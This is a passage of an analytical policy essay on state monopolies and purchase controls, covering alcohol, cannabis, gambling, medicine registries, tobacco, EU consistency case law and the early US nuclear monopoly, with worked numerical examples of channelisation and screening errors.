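Most of this research measures alcohol sold inside a country or state, but the harm depends on how much its residents drink. Suppose residents buy 100 litres at home and 15 abroad. A reform raises home sales to 105 litres, but 3 of the extra 5 litres replace foreign purchases. Recorded sales rise by 5%, while drinking rises by less than 2%, from 115 litres to 117. When a monopoly is tightened, sales figures likewise overstate the fall in drinking, because some purchases have only moved across the border.

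The size of the error varies. In Iowa, the team that found large effects saw no sign that sales had shifted across state lines. In Finland, travellers' imports and foreign online orders have made up around 15% of consumption. Mäkelä and Norström estimate that each extra litre travellers bring home reduces Finnish sales by only about 0.3 litres, so most imported alcohol adds to what people drink. They warn that the true figure may be somewhat higher because the import data are imprecise.

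The data have since become worse. At the start of 2025 THL replaced its telephone interviews about foreign purchases with an internet panel, and the two methods produced such different results that it could not publish a figure for total consumption that year. It expects the gap in the series to last until at least 2027. Researchers will have trouble telling whether the 2024 reform changed how much Finns drink or only where they buy it.

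### Cannabis

When a cannabis monopoly opens, unlike an alcohol monopoly, nearly all the existing trade is illegal. A rise in legal sales can therefore mean that people are using more cannabis, or that they are using the same amount from a safer source. Such a rise would count against an alcohol reform, but it may be the goal of a cannabis reform.

Canada legalised cannabis in October 2018 and let each province decide who could sell it. Quebec chose a public company, the Société québécoise du cannabis, whereas Ontario and Alberta license private shops. Quebec has roughly a hundred shops, while Ontario, with less than twice the population, has well over a thousand. Quebec also raised its minimum age to 21 in 2020, when most provinces used 19, and it does not allow cannabis sweets or chocolates.

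Those differences make it hard to credit public ownership with any better result in Quebec. Daniel Myran and colleagues (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2023) compared hospital admissions of young children for cannabis poisoning. Admissions rose everywhere after legalisation, but once edible products went on sale, they rose much further in Ontario, Alberta and British Columbia than in Quebec. The obvious explanation is that toddlers will eat cannabis sweets but not dried flowers. Ontario could ban the sweets too and keep its private shops. The ban would protect children whoever owned the shops, though a public retailer with no shareholders may find it easier to accept.

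Uruguay legalised cannabis in 2013. The state licenses a few private companies to grow the crop, sets the price, and lets pharmacies, rather than state shops, sell it to registered adult residents within a fixed limit. Residents may instead grow a few plants at home or join a growers' club, but they must choose only one of these three sources. Advertising cannabis is illegal.

This is close to a monopoly in its effects, because the state decides what the licensed growers produce and sets the price. Its main weakness has been that it reaches too few users. Pharmacy sales began only in 2017, and few pharmacies took part, partly because banks that feared breaking American law threatened to close their accounts. The first varieties were weak, and tourists could not buy them. Many users stayed with illegal dealers, and the government later added stronger varieties to win some of them back. Making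 a legal product weaker so that it is safer can therefore lose customers to illegal sellers.

### Gambling

Gambling regulators use the term "channelisation" for the share of demand that legal suppliers meet, as opposed to illegal or foreign ones. A high share is especially hard to achieve in online gambling, because players can reach a foreign casino as easily as a domestic one and no goods have to cross a border.

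Regulators usually calculate channelisation from gambling revenue, which is what players stake minus what they win back. They know the legal operators' revenue from tax returns but have to estimate the rest from surveys, web traffic or payment data. If legal revenue is €800 million and the estimate for foreign sites is €200 million, channelisation is 80%. If the foreign sites actually make €400 million, it is 67%.

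The channelisation rate also depends on whether it is measured by stakes or by revenue. If players stake €1 billion with legal sites that keep 10% of it and another €1 billion with foreign sites that keep 5%, channelisation is 50% by stakes but 67% by revenue.

People with a stake in the channelisation rate, the share of gambling that takes place with licensed companies, can dispute it for years. Sweden opened online gambling to licensed companies in 2019, and its regulator has put the rate at around 85%. Gambling companies have published lower figures and use them to argue against higher taxes and tighter limits on bonuses, which they say drive players to unlicensed sites. The companies may be right, but they would benefit from avoiding these measures either way.

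Harm can also rise even as channelisation improves. For example, people might lose €100 million a year online under a monopoly, half of it to foreign sites. If the government then licenses private companies and advertising grows, total losses might rise to €130 million, with 10% going to foreign sites. Channelisation would rise from 50% to 90%, but legal losses would grow by €67 million while foreign losses fell by only €37 million. The reform would reduce harm only if a euro lost on a foreign site did more than about 1.8 times as much damage as a euro lost on a legal one. That could be true if foreign sites ignore addicts' requests to be barred, but the claim needs evidence.

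Finland is ending part of its state gambling monopoly because foreign sites were taking around half of what Finns spent on gambling online. The state company, Veikkaus, had the exclusive right to offer gambling, but playing on foreign sites was not a crime. In December 2025 parliament voted to license private companies for online betting and casino games, and they are due to start on 1 July 2027. Veikkaus will keep its monopoly on lotteries, scratch cards and physical slot machines. The government argues that licensed companies have to follow Finnish rules on player protection, while unlicensed foreign ones can ignore them.

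Norway has kept its exclusive system, in which the state company Norsk Tipping runs most gambling and a foundation runs horse betting. The government argues that competing companies would advertise more and create more problem gamblers. To keep foreign gambling sites out, it forbids banks to process payments to them and, since 2025, has had internet providers block them.

In July 2007 Norway removed every privately run slot machine from shops and cafés. Calls to the national gambling helpline fell sharply as soon as the machines were gone, so the first improvement came from a temporary prohibition. Norsk Tipping, the state monopoly, later installed a smaller number of machines with limits on losses, and these did not undo the improvement.

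## How do such regimes decide who may buy, and how much?

Norsk Tipping could limit customers' losses on its new slot machines only because it knew who was playing. Each player needed a personal card, and a central server added up each player's losses. According to WHO, today's Nordic alcohol monopolies rely mainly on measures that treat all adults alike, such as short opening hours and a ban on promotional pricing. Individual limits can allow some people more than others, but then somebody has to judge applicants, keep records on them and decide when to cut them off.

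### Sweden's ration book

From 1916 until 1955, Swedes needed a ration book, or *motbok*, to buy spirits. Ivan Bratt, the doctor behind the system, had originally wanted to let people buy freely and take away the right only from those who misused alcohol. Gothenburg tried something similar in 1912. Men over 21 with no official record of drunkenness could buy from one particular shop, which recorded their purchases. Anyone who bought more than about 8 litres a month had to explain why. But the temperance movement wanted a maximum set in advance, and the national system adopted one.

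An applicant, usually at least 25, filled in a long form for the local alcohol company, which then looked into their personal circumstances. The Local's *The most drunken country in Europe* (2018) quotes the researcher Harold Holder on what the company considered, including family situation, bad credit, unpaid taxes, poverty and complaints about past drunkenness. A 1922 article in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, compared applying for the book to applying for a passport. Successful applicants had to buy from one assigned shop and sign a slip for every purchase. The company could withdraw the book if the holder committed a drunkenness offence, fell behind on taxes or received poor relief.

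The maximum ration was four litres of spirits a month, cut to three in 1941. Unmarried men typically got two litres a month, and married men with families and good incomes got the most. An unmarried woman aged 30 or over might get one or two litres a quarter, at most a third of the typical single man's ration. A wife had no ration book of her own if her husband had one. Restaurants usually served a man 15 centilitres of spirits and a woman half that, and only with cooked food.

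Time, reporting Bratt's resignation as head of the national spirits company, wrote that drinking and arrests for drunkenness had both roughly halved in 15 years and that Swedes gave him the credit. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the ration book from the effects of other changes. Lenke (1990), in *Svensk alkoholpolitik i historiskt perspektiv*, points out that Swedes under the system drank about twice as much in total as people in Denmark or England, which relied on high taxes. Many temperance campaigners thought the ration encouraged drinking, because people treated it as an entitlement and bought all of it.

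The system's clearest effect was on how unequally people drank. The sociologist Norström explains this in *Konsumtionsfördelning och alkoholskador* by the price of each additional drink. Under rationing, spirits were fairly cheap up to the limit, but anyone who wanted more had to pay restaurant or black-market prices. When Sweden abolished the ration book in October 1955, it also raised taxes, and spirits prices rose by more than 40% in three years. Light drinkers now paid more, while heavy drinkers could buy as much as they liked for less than they had been paying above the limit.

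Norström tested this with records of men's spirits purchases in 1946 and 1967. His measure of inequality, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), rose from 0.49 to 1.54. In surveys of how much alcohol men drank, it rose less, from 0.88 six months before abolition to 1.24 in 1967.

Between 1954 and 1980, alcohol consumption in Sweden rose by 34%, but deaths from liver cirrhosis tripled. Norström projected men's deaths for the same rise in consumption, first with drinking distributed as it was under rationing and then with the later, more unequal distribution. The difference accounted for most or all of the exceptional rise in deaths, depending on how large an effect he assumed average consumption has on deaths. He had to take the size of that effect from other countries' data. The 1967 figures also come twelve years after rationing ended, by which time grocery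 shops were selling stronger beer, so the end of rationing may not explain the whole change in distribution.

Drunkenness offences doubled in Sweden after the reform, but *Righteousness or the right to drink* notes that the country relaxed its rules on medium-strength beer at about the same time. Finland revised its milder version of the Bratt system in the same decade without a similar increase. One explanation is that Sweden's much stricter rules had created more pent-up demand.

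Refusing someone a book did not keep them from drinking either. People without one committed about 75% of drunkenness offences, so alcohol still reached them through friends, restaurants or illegal sellers. This does not mean that refusal was useless, because the companies had refused many of these people for drinking heavily.

Norström doesn't conclude that every country should ration alcohol. Heavy drinkers suffer a large share of cirrhosis, so a limit aimed at them can prevent much of it. Family and workplace problems are spread more evenly among drinkers, so a general fall in consumption does more to reduce them. He also doubts that a modern government could find a practical way to make the last drink cost more than the first.

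### Norway's loss limits

Norsk Tipping asks much less about its customers than Bratt's companies did. Customers register under their own names so the company can check that they are at least 18 and add up their results across all its games. They must choose a personal loss limit before they can play, as Science Norway reports. The limit can't exceed 20,000 kroner (about $2,000) a month. Once a customer's losses minus winnings reach the limit, they can't gamble with the company again until the next month.

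The government announced the 20,000-kroner ceiling after several thousand players were put under observation for heavy spending, according to NewsInEnglish.no (2016). In June 2023 the company cut it to 2,000 kroner for customers under 20, whom it considers more vulnerable, and Public Gaming's *Norwegian operator 'Norsk Tipping' adopts tighter loss limit for under-20s* (2023) adds that the riskiest games have lower limits. Older customers all have the same ceiling, whatever their means. A uniform ceiling avoids the intrusive judgments of the Bratt system, but 20,000 kroner is around a third of average monthly pay before tax, and many people would be in serious trouble if they lost much less than that every month.

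Because play is registered, the company can also contact people who lose a lot. Jakob Jonsson and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with the 0.5% of customers who had lost the most. Some received a phone call about their losses, some a letter, and some nothing. Over the following year, expected losses (the amount staked multiplied by the average share the company keeps) fell by 30% in the phone group, 13% in the letter group and 7% in the group that was not contacted. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of years, but the trial tested the effect of contacting customers, not of the ceiling. One researcher also told Science Norway that studies need to follow gamblers for longer, since some relapse after a long time.

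The trial also measured gambling only at Norsk Tipping. As with alcohol sales, the company's figures overstate the fall if some customers just moved their gambling to foreign sites. This is a real possibility, since Norsk Tipping estimated that it had only about 60% of Norway's online casino market in 2023. Hoffmann, in *Experience with global mandatory loss limits*, says that the benefits of such limits far outweigh the drawbacks, but he is an adviser at the company and helped design its approach.

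National surveys are more useful here because they cover all gambling. *Gambling problems halved in Norway thanks to successful policy*, from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, reports a University of Bergen survey in which gambling problems had halved since 2019 and Norwegians were gambling less outside the monopoly. If the limits had mainly driven heavy gamblers abroad, gambling outside the monopoly should have grown.

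But Norway also blocked more payments to foreign sites and restricted advertising in those years, so the improvement can't be attributed to the limits alone. The 20,000-kroner ceiling was not enough by itself. Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths (2018), in *The effect of loss-limit reminders on gambling behavior*, put problem gambling at just under 1% of Norwegian adults. By 2019, three years after the government announced the ceiling, the Bergen researchers' estimate had risen to 1.4%.

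### Medicine registries in the United States

A prescription is a kind of buyer licence. For a few medicines, including isotretinoin and clozapine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has added a registry that must approve each supply. Isotretinoin, a treatment for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects if a patient takes it while pregnant. Clozapine often helps people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but in roughly 1% of patients it causes a dangerous loss of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria.

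| | Isotretinoin | Clozapine, until 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Prescribers, pharmacies and patients | Prescribers, pharmacies and patients |
| What the patient needs | If able to become pregnant, a negative test every month and two forms of contraception or a commitment to abstinence | A blood test every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six, then every month |
| What the registry records | Test results, contraception and counselling | Neutrophil counts |
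| What stops the supply | A positive or missing test, or failure to collect the drug in time | A missing or dangerously low count, unless the prescriber justifies continuing |

The isotretinoin registry, iPLEDGE, replaced a looser scheme in 2006. Shin and colleagues (2011) compared the two in a large Californian health system. Pregnancies during treatment fell from 3.11 to 2.67 per 1,000 courses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that the extra registration added little. It doesn't show that testing is useless, since patients under the earlier scheme also had pregnancy tests. A monthly test can stop a pregnant patient from getting more of the drug, but nothing in the registry shows whether she uses the contraception she has declared.

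National reports look more encouraging. Tkachenko and colleagues (2019) counted 768 reports of pregnancy to the FDA in 2006, and between 218 and 310 in each year after 2011. But doctors and patients don't report every case, and their reporting habits may have changed.

The drawbacks of the registry are easier to see. A patient who can become pregnant has to collect the drug within seven days of the test. For years, anyone who missed the first seven-day window had to wait 19 days before trying again. In 2023 the FDA told manufacturers to drop this delay. In December 2021 iPLEDGE moved to a new website, which locked out many doctors, pharmacists and patients. Some patients had to interrupt treatment, including men who posed no risk of pregnancy.

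There is better evidence that the controls on clozapine saved lives. Honigfeld and colleagues (1998) followed 99,502 patients in the manufacturer's registry over its first five years. They found 382 cases of the severe blood disorder and 12 deaths. They would have expected 995 cases and 149 deaths at the rates seen before the drug went on sale. The estimate depends on those earlier rates, and the researchers worked for the manufacturer, but the gap is large.

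However, blood tests prevent these deaths, and doctors can order them without a registry. Meanwhile, too few patients were getting clozapine. Stroup and colleagues (2014) studied Americans on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Even among patients whose records suggested that other drugs had failed, clozapine made up only 5.5% of new antipsychotic treatments. The registry was one reason, but frequent blood tests also put patients off, and many psychiatrists had little experience with the drug.

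The clozapine registry also had a troubled relaunch in November 2021, when every prescriber and pharmacy had to register again. Stopping clozapine suddenly can bring psychosis back, so within days the FDA let pharmacists supply the drug without the registry's approval. In 2024 its advisers voted 14 to 1 that the registry was no longer necessary for safe use, and the FDA ended it in 2025. The FDA still recommends the blood tests, but a missing result no longer automatically stops a pharmacist from supplying the drug.

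### The cost of a wrong refusal

Screening tends to refuse many harmless people when dangerous ones are rare. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a good and 100 of them would use it to hurt others. A check stops 90 of the 100 but also wrongly refuses 2% of everyone else, which is 1,998 people. About 96% of its refusals are then mistakes. The check is worth having only if stopping one dangerous buyer prevents more than 22 times the harm caused by refusing one legitimate buyer. This condition is easy to meet for a pathogen but hard to meet for a bottle of vodka. The same calculation applies to vetting laboratory staff or checking the identity of AI users.

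An appeal process can improve the result. If it reinstates 80% of the people wrongly refused but also lets through 9 of the 90 dangerous applicants, the check stops 81 dangerous applicants and refuses about 400 legitimate buyers. That lowers the number of legitimate buyers refused for each dangerous applicant stopped from 22 to about 5. Appeals help less when the decision comes too late to help the applicant, as with a patient who has already relapsed.

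Who decides also matters. Bratt admitted that his system was one-tenth law and nine-tenths application, and companies differed in how they treated similar applicants. After abolishing the system, Sweden kept lists of alcohol abusers whom the shops could not serve, but it scrapped the lists in 1977. A later proposal to Sweden's parliament would have brought back individual purchase bans but given Systembolaget no say in whether a ban was justified. The shops would only have enforced bans requested by a public authority, a care institution or the buyer. This would have protected buyers from a shopkeeper's prejudices and given them an identifiable decision to challenge.

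A uniform rule removes most of that discretion but can still treat groups unequally. Many people of African descent naturally have low neutrophil counts but are no more prone to infection. Until 2015, American patients normally needed a count of at least 2,000 per microlitre to start clozapine, which excluded some people with this trait for no medical reason. The FDA then introduced a separate threshold of 1,000 for them. It also let doctors restart the drug, if the likely benefit outweighed the risk, in patients whom the old rules had permanently barred after a severe fall in their count.

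All these regimes collect information that people would normally keep private. The Swedish companies held files on customers' incomes, families and police records, and iPLEDGE asks patients about contraception every month. Another proposal to the Swedish parliament would have required a card to buy alcohol, backed by a central register. People would have lost the card for drug dealing and other crimes as well as alcohol offences. The proposal's backers accepted that Sweden would first have to change its secrecy laws.

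A regulator can reduce this intrusion by separating the decision from the sale. A shop enforcing a ration needs to know whether a card is valid and how much its holder may still buy, but not why the holder has that limit. But the seller then knows too little to notice when a customer is in trouble. Norsk Tipping could phone the customers who had lost the most only because it had kept detailed records of their losses.

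## What do advertising limits and revenue rules achieve?

Advertising limits and revenue rules restrict the seller, whereas ration books and loss limits restrict the buyer. Advertising limits take away a supplier's means of selling more. Revenue rules set what the supplier may earn and who receives the profit, which removes its reason to sell more. The Swedish city of Gothenburg introduced the most influential revenue rule in 1865, half a century before Bratt's ration book.

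### The Gothenburg company

A Swedish law of 1855 let a town give all its licences for selling spirits, by the glass or by the bottle, to a single company. According to Blomquist and von Koch's *The Temperance Movement*, the town of Falun had devised the arrangement in 1850, but Gothenburg developed it fully, and it became known as the Gothenburg system. Shareholders could receive no more than 6% a year on the money they had paid in, and the rest of the profit went to the town.

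The 6% cap left the shareholders with very little. A period account reproduced in *The Gothenburg Licensing System part one* (2018) gives their paid-in capital as £5,700, so they could receive at most £342 a year between them, while the surplus averaged £30,000. Investing more couldn't raise this much, because the company's capital was limited to £11,000, and 6% of that is £660. Without a limit on capital, a cap on the rate of return is much weaker, because the owners can keep adding to the capital it applies to.

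The cap did not remove the bar staff's incentive to sell. At first the Gothenburg company hired former publicans and paid them partly by a percentage of sales, which worked so badly that it changed to fixed salaries. Managers could still keep the profit on food, soft drinks and cigars, and until 1893 on beer too, so they earned more by selling a customer dinner than another glass of spirits. When two employees were equally good candidates for promotion, companies of this kind preferred the one who had sold less.

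Reformers called this "disinterested management", meaning management with no financial stake. They expected it to make other restrictions easier, because a salaried manager, unlike a publican, doesn't lose money by closing early. The idea spread to Britain and then to Australia. *The Gothenburg system, monopolies and the community good* describes 12 community-owned hotels in South Australia that grew out of it.

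Spirits drinking fell under the system. *Sweden. Its People and its Industry*, an early twentieth-century handbook, reports that Swedish towns had 216 spirits licences per 100,000 people in 1870 and 80 in 1900, and that spirits consumption in Gothenburg fell by about 45% in twenty years. But the companies didn't control beer, so some drinkers probably switched to it, and spirits also became more expensive. It is unclear from these figures how much of the fall came from removing the profit motive.

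Some companies formally complied with the rules but undermined their purpose. An official inquiry in the 1890s found that 34 had transferred all their licences to other sellers, which restored the profit motive, and that eight had only two shareholders. *Public Control of the Liquor Traffic* (Rowntree and Sherwell, 1903) reports a marked improvement after Sweden tightened the law in 1895. By 1901, only five of the 99 companies with licences to sell by the glass had transferred them all. Rowntree and Sherwell were temperance reformers who wanted Britain to adopt a similar system, but they also reported a complaint that companies in four small places still paid their managers commission.

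### Who should receive the surplus?

Gothenburg originally promised to spend the surplus on improving the lives of the working classes. In 1868, three years after the system began, the town insisted on using the surplus to reduce local taxes instead. Every glass of spirits sold then saved taxpayers money, including those who never drank, and any fall in sales meant higher taxes or less spending.

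By about 1900, 87 of Sweden's 92 towns had adopted the system. The Swedish handbook attributes this partly to the law, which gave financial privileges to towns that adopted it. Rowntree and Sherwell supported company control but thought it dangerous to use the profits for tax relief. They also thought the Gothenburg company had behaved too much like a business until its board changed in 1874. After that, it kept closing bars and opened alcohol-free reading rooms, which received 456,314 visits in 1902. So a town's financial interest didn't always determine how its company behaved.

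Towns under the Swedish arrangement depended on the surplus from spirits sales even if it didn't lower taxes. Some defenders of the arrangement argued that it didn't, because towns spent the money on things they would otherwise have gone without, but a school paid for with spirits money still needs that money the next year.

Norway tried to avoid the problem when it authorised similar companies in 1871. Their surplus had to go to causes that benefited the public, which in practice meant ones the town wasn't already obliged to fund. This kept the money out of the town's ordinary budget, but other people came to want it. In one fishing town in western Norway, the company used to close its bars for three weeks when the fishermen came home with their year's earnings. A local doctor wanted to build a hospital, but the company couldn't spare the money, so it opened the bars during those weeks.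 After three years the extra sales had paid for the hospital. This seems to have been exceptional, but everyone involved had a good motive, which is why such a conflict of interest is hard to notice.

In 1894 Norway again changed who received the profits, sending 65% to the state. If closing a bar cut a company's surplus by 1,000 kroner, the people and causes in its town now lost at most 350 kroner in total, instead of the full 1,000.

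| Scheme | Who received the surplus |
|---|---|
| Gothenburg, 1865–1868 | The town, to improve the lives of workers |
| Gothenburg, from 1868 | The town, to reduce local taxes |
| Swedish towns, 1890s | Usually 70% to the town, 20% to central government and 10% to the local agricultural society |
| Norway, from 1871 | Local causes that the town didn't already have to fund |
| Norway, from 1894 | 65% to the state |

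The same Norwegian law let all men and women over 25 vote on whether their town should sell spirits at all. *The Position in Norway* counts 32 towns that had a company and 29 that had voted for prohibition, so nearly half of these towns were willing to give up the money. This suggests that the Norwegian rule worked better than the Swedish one, although Norway's temperance movement might have won those votes anyway. Berner reports in *Social Conditions* that the number of bars in Norwegian towns fell from 501 in 1871 to about 130 by the end of the century. Some of that fall came from prohibition rather than the companies' restraint.

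Rowntree and Sherwell also thought that company control changed the politics of alcohol. Norway's distillers no longer had bars through which to influence voters, but its brewers still did. Rowntree and Sherwell believed this was why the 1894 law covered spirits and not beer.

The dispute over earmarked money has continued into this century. Until 2024, the profits of Finland's gambling monopoly, Veikkaus, went by law to causes such as sport, the arts, science and social welfare, so charities that helped people with gambling problems depended on gambling losses for funding. Finland now pays the profits into the general budget, and parliament decides separately what the charities receive. This gives the charities less reason to want more gambling, but the finance ministry still gains from it.

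### Fosdick and Scott's plan for America

The United States had to design new alcohol laws quickly when national Prohibition ended in 1933. John D. Rockefeller Jr., who had donated heavily to the Prohibition cause before changing his mind, asked the lawyer Raymond Fosdick and the engineer Albert Scott for a plan. Time's *Prohibition Next Control* reported that the plan treated private profit as "the core of the problem".

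Fosdick and Scott's *Toward Liquor Control* (1933) recommends that each state open its own shops for spirits, fortified wine and strong beer, and sell them only by the bottle. Private firms would still make the drinks, because Fosdick and Scott blamed nearly all the harm on overstimulated retail sales. The shops would meet only "unstimulated demand", their term for what people would buy without encouragement. No employee would earn more for selling more.

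A monopoly would also have power over manufacturers' advertising. Fosdick and Scott doubted that a state could ban alcohol advertising by law, since national magazines and radio stations reached every state. But a state that was the only buyer could write an advertising code and refuse to stock the products of any manufacturer that broke it, or charge more for them. It could also change prices without disputes with shopkeepers over the value of their stock, and sell a milder drink at a loss to draw people away from spirits.

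Fosdick and Scott wanted all the profit to go to the state treasury, with none earmarked, even for temperance education. They feared that earmarking would let the needs of hospitals or pensioners influence how much alcohol the state sold. Their plan relies heavily on the independence of three directors, who would serve nine-year terms and approve their own budget, and whom the governor could remove only for cause. But treasury officials would still want the money, and a legislature can rewrite the law that protects the directors.

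South Carolina had earlier run a liquor monopoly without such protection, from the 1890s until 1906. It paid its sales agents according to how much they sold and put politicians in charge. In the monopoly's last five years, the state board tolerated illegal bars as long as they bought their supplies from the state. Fosdick and Scott regarded this as a system of private licences that was public only in name.

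They urged states to act quickly, while there was no legal liquor trade to compensate or to lobby against them. The states adopted different systems, and Byse's *Alcoholic Beverage Control Before Repeal* lists prohibition, state monopoly and licensing among them. Seventeen states still control wholesale or retail sales of spirits, or both, and many of them value the income.

### How the Nordic shops sell today

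The Nordic alcohol monopolies apply many of the same ideas. They keep managers' pay separate from sales, offer no discounts and set every retail price by a published formula. Systembolaget adds a percentage of the supplier's price plus a fixed amount per container, whoever made the drink. Suppliers therefore can't buy a better position by offering the shop a larger cut.

WHO describes shops designed to get customers out quickly, with no music and no products near the checkout, where people queuing might buy on impulse. Larger Systembolaget shops have a trolley near the till with a sign asking customers whether they need everything they've picked up, and staff return anything left in it to the shelves. WHO reports no trial of the trolley, so its effect on sales is unknown.

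A retail monopoly that doesn't advertise can prevent a lot of alcohol advertising without a separate law. WHO notes that retailers pay for nearly half of alcohol advertising in traditional Australian media. Producers can still promote their brands unless the government restricts them too.

The evidence for minimum alcohol prices is stronger. Several Canadian provinces with liquor monopolies set them before other governments did. Tim Stockwell and colleagues studied Saskatchewan's 2010 increase and estimated that a 10% rise in minimum prices reduced alcohol consumption by 8.4%. They used the monopoly's sales records, which would miss any switch to home-made or smuggled alcohol. Scotland has had a minimum price since 2018, even though private shops sell alcohol there.

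### Do advertising limits work on their own?

The evidence doesn't settle whether alcohol advertising increases drinking or only persuades drinkers to change brands, as alcohol companies say. If the companies are right, an advertising ban would protect established brands without reducing drinking.

Nandi Siegfried and colleagues (2014) reviewed the research for the Cochrane network and found only four studies that met their standards. Three were about changes in Canadian provinces' advertising rules. The reviewers combined the two that covered the introduction of a ban and estimated that beer consumption rose by 1.1%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 7%. In the fourth study, young Dutch men drank more while watching a film if the commercial breaks included alcohol advertisements, but this was an effect over one evening and may not last.

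Norway banned nearly all alcohol advertising in 1975, which allows a longer test. Ingeborg Rossow (2021) estimated that the ban reduced recorded sales by around 7%. She looked for a lasting change in the sales trend after the ban, but this method can't rule out that something else in Norway caused the drop at the same time. The estimate also covers only recorded sales.

Research on tobacco helps explain why the results vary. Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka (2000) compared 22 rich countries and found that comprehensive advertising bans reduced tobacco use, while limited bans had little or no effect. Companies facing a limited ban can move their money from television to magazines, sponsorship or discounts. If the same is true of alcohol, the Nordic restrictions probably do more together than any one would alone. That would also make the separate effect of advertising limits hard to measure.

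European law can make a comprehensive advertising ban difficult to keep. In 2001 the European Court of Justice considered Sweden's ban on alcohol advertising in magazines, after a food magazine printed advertisements for wine and whisky. The court pointed out that such a ban hurts foreign products more, because people already know the local ones. It accepted that protecting health could justify the ban but left a Swedish court to decide whether a milder rule would be enough. The Swedish court found the ban disproportionate, and Sweden then allowed print advertisements for drinks with up to 15% alcohol.

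### China's tobacco monopoly

China has almost the opposite arrangement for cigarettes. The State Tobacco Monopoly Administration regulates the trade, and the China National Tobacco Corporation makes nearly all the cigarettes and sells them to several million licensed shops. The two bodies are one organisation with two names and the same leaders, so the people who enforce the rules are also responsible for sales.

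The organisation sells about 2.4 trillion cigarettes a year. Most estimates put this at more than 40% of the world total, although WHO's survey of alcohol monopolies gives a third. For 2024, the tobacco administration reported taxes and profits of about 1.6 trillion yuan, of which about 1.54 trillion (around $215 billion) went to the state. That equals roughly 7% of the government's general budget revenue. Some tobacco-growing provinces, such as Yunnan, depend much more heavily on the industry.

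The effect of two Chinese tobacco tax increases on smoking depended on whether the state monopoly raised retail prices. In 2009 the monopoly absorbed the increase and left retail prices almost unchanged, so the tax moved money from the monopoly's profits to the treasury and gave smokers no new reason to smoke less. In 2015 the government raised the wholesale tax from 5% to 11% and added a small charge per cigarette, and the monopoly passed the increase on to smokers. Sales fell in 2015 and 2016, then began to rise again. A state monopoly can use prices to reduce smoking, but the Chinese government would have to accept lower sales from one of its largest sources of income.

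The conflict of interest has also affected health policy. Until 2018, the ministry that supervised the tobacco monopoly also led China's work on the international tobacco control treaty, a job the health authorities have since taken over. China bans most tobacco advertising, but spending on good causes can also promote a product. The monopoly paid for primary schools in poor areas and put its name on some of them, and one in Sichuan displayed a slogan that tobacco would help pupils succeed.

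### The European consistency test

European courts have had to decide when a government may keep a monopoly that it says protects the public. Harry Franzén, a Swedish grocer, faced prosecution in 1995 for selling wine in his shop (Brett, 2021, *A Short History of … Scandinavia's Alcohol Monopolies*). He argued that Systembolaget's monopoly broke European trade law.

In *Franzén* (1997), the European Court of Justice allowed Sweden to keep its retail monopoly as long as the monopoly treated products from other member states as well as Swedish ones. The court examined how Systembolaget chose its products, where it had shops and how it promoted what it sold, and found no discrimination. It did object to Sweden's import licensing system, which made importing harder and more expensive. Neutrality is so important to Systembolaget because it could lose the legal basis for its monopoly if it favoured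 Swedish beer.

*Franzén* was about equal treatment, not whether the monopoly reduced drinking. A stricter test developed in gambling cases. Gambling is a service, and giving one company the exclusive right to provide it keeps out companies that lawfully offer it from other member states. A government must therefore have a good reason for doing so, such as preventing addiction or fraud, and its policy must actually serve that aim.

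The leading case is *Gambelli* (2003). Gambelli and more than a hundred other people in Italy ran agencies that passed bets to a British bookmaker. Italy allowed only its own licensees to take such bets, and prosecuted the agents. It said the restriction protected gamblers and the public, but according to the Italian court, it was also expanding its own betting and gaming to raise money. The European Court of Justice ruled that restrictions must limit betting in a "consistent and systematic manner". A state that encourages people to gamble for the benefit of its treasury can't exclude competitors on the grounds that gambling must be reduced. Losing tax revenue isn't a valid justification either.

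A state can avoid the ruling by claiming a different aim. Italy said it wanted to draw gamblers away from criminals, not to reduce gambling. In a later Italian case, *Placanica* (2007), the court accepted that a "controlled expansion" of legal gambling could serve that aim. People won't leave illegal bookmakers unless the legal ones are attractive, which may require a wide range of games and some advertising. This reasoning is the legal basis for what courts call channelling.

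The court set limits on such advertising in *Markus Stoß* (2010), a group of cases about German states' betting and lottery monopolies. A monopoly may advertise only as much as it needs to bring gamblers to legal games. It may not make gambling seem trivial, tempt people with pictures of large winnings, or improve gambling's image by pointing to the good causes it funds. A year later, in an Austrian case, the court distinguished between a monopoly that tries to win or keep existing gamblers and one that tries to enlarge the market. A monopoly could probably advertise where to find the legal lottery, but it probably couldn't show a winner on a yacht or a new sports hall paid for by players.

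The test is harder to apply to a whole campaign, because the same advertisement can attract both illegal gamblers and people who have never gambled. A government also has to show that illegal gambling is a real problem and that its advertising is proportionate to that problem. The government could compare the number of new customers with the fall in illegal play, but estimates of illegal play are often poor.

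A court reviewing a gambling monopoly also looks at how the state treats other forms of gambling. Germany's states defended their monopoly on sports betting as a way to prevent addiction, but the authorities let commercial slot machines spread, even though these are more addictive. The European judges said German courts could reasonably conclude that the monopoly no longer served its stated purpose.

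But a state can pass the consistency test without reducing gambling, because it can stop claiming that it needs a monopoly instead of restraining the one it has. After the German monopolies began losing in court, Germany's states agreed in 2012 to license private betting companies, although they didn't issue the first national licences until 2020.

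## How are nuclear material and dangerous pathogens kept under control?

When Germany's states licensed private betting companies, the main risk was more gambling, but one mistake with plutonium or smallpox could kill thousands of people. Even so, the United States gave up state ownership of nuclear material after only 18 years, and most American laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens are outside the federal government.

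### From state ownership to licences

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a strict state monopoly in the United States. A new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over the wartime bomb programme from the Army. The government took ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. This included material not yet produced, according to *Nuclear Power*, a Michigan Law Review article. The Act also barred sharing industrial know-how with other countries until there were "effective and enforceable safeguards" against its use in weapons.

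The monopoly depended partly on secrets that other countries soon worked out. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and Britain did so in 1952. *Atomic Energy Acts*, an encyclopedia entry, treats the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953 as the turning point, after which the United States needed allies more than extreme secrecy. Domestic politics also favored loosening the monopoly, because Republicans had always wanted private companies to develop nuclear power and now had a majority on the congressional committee responsible for it.

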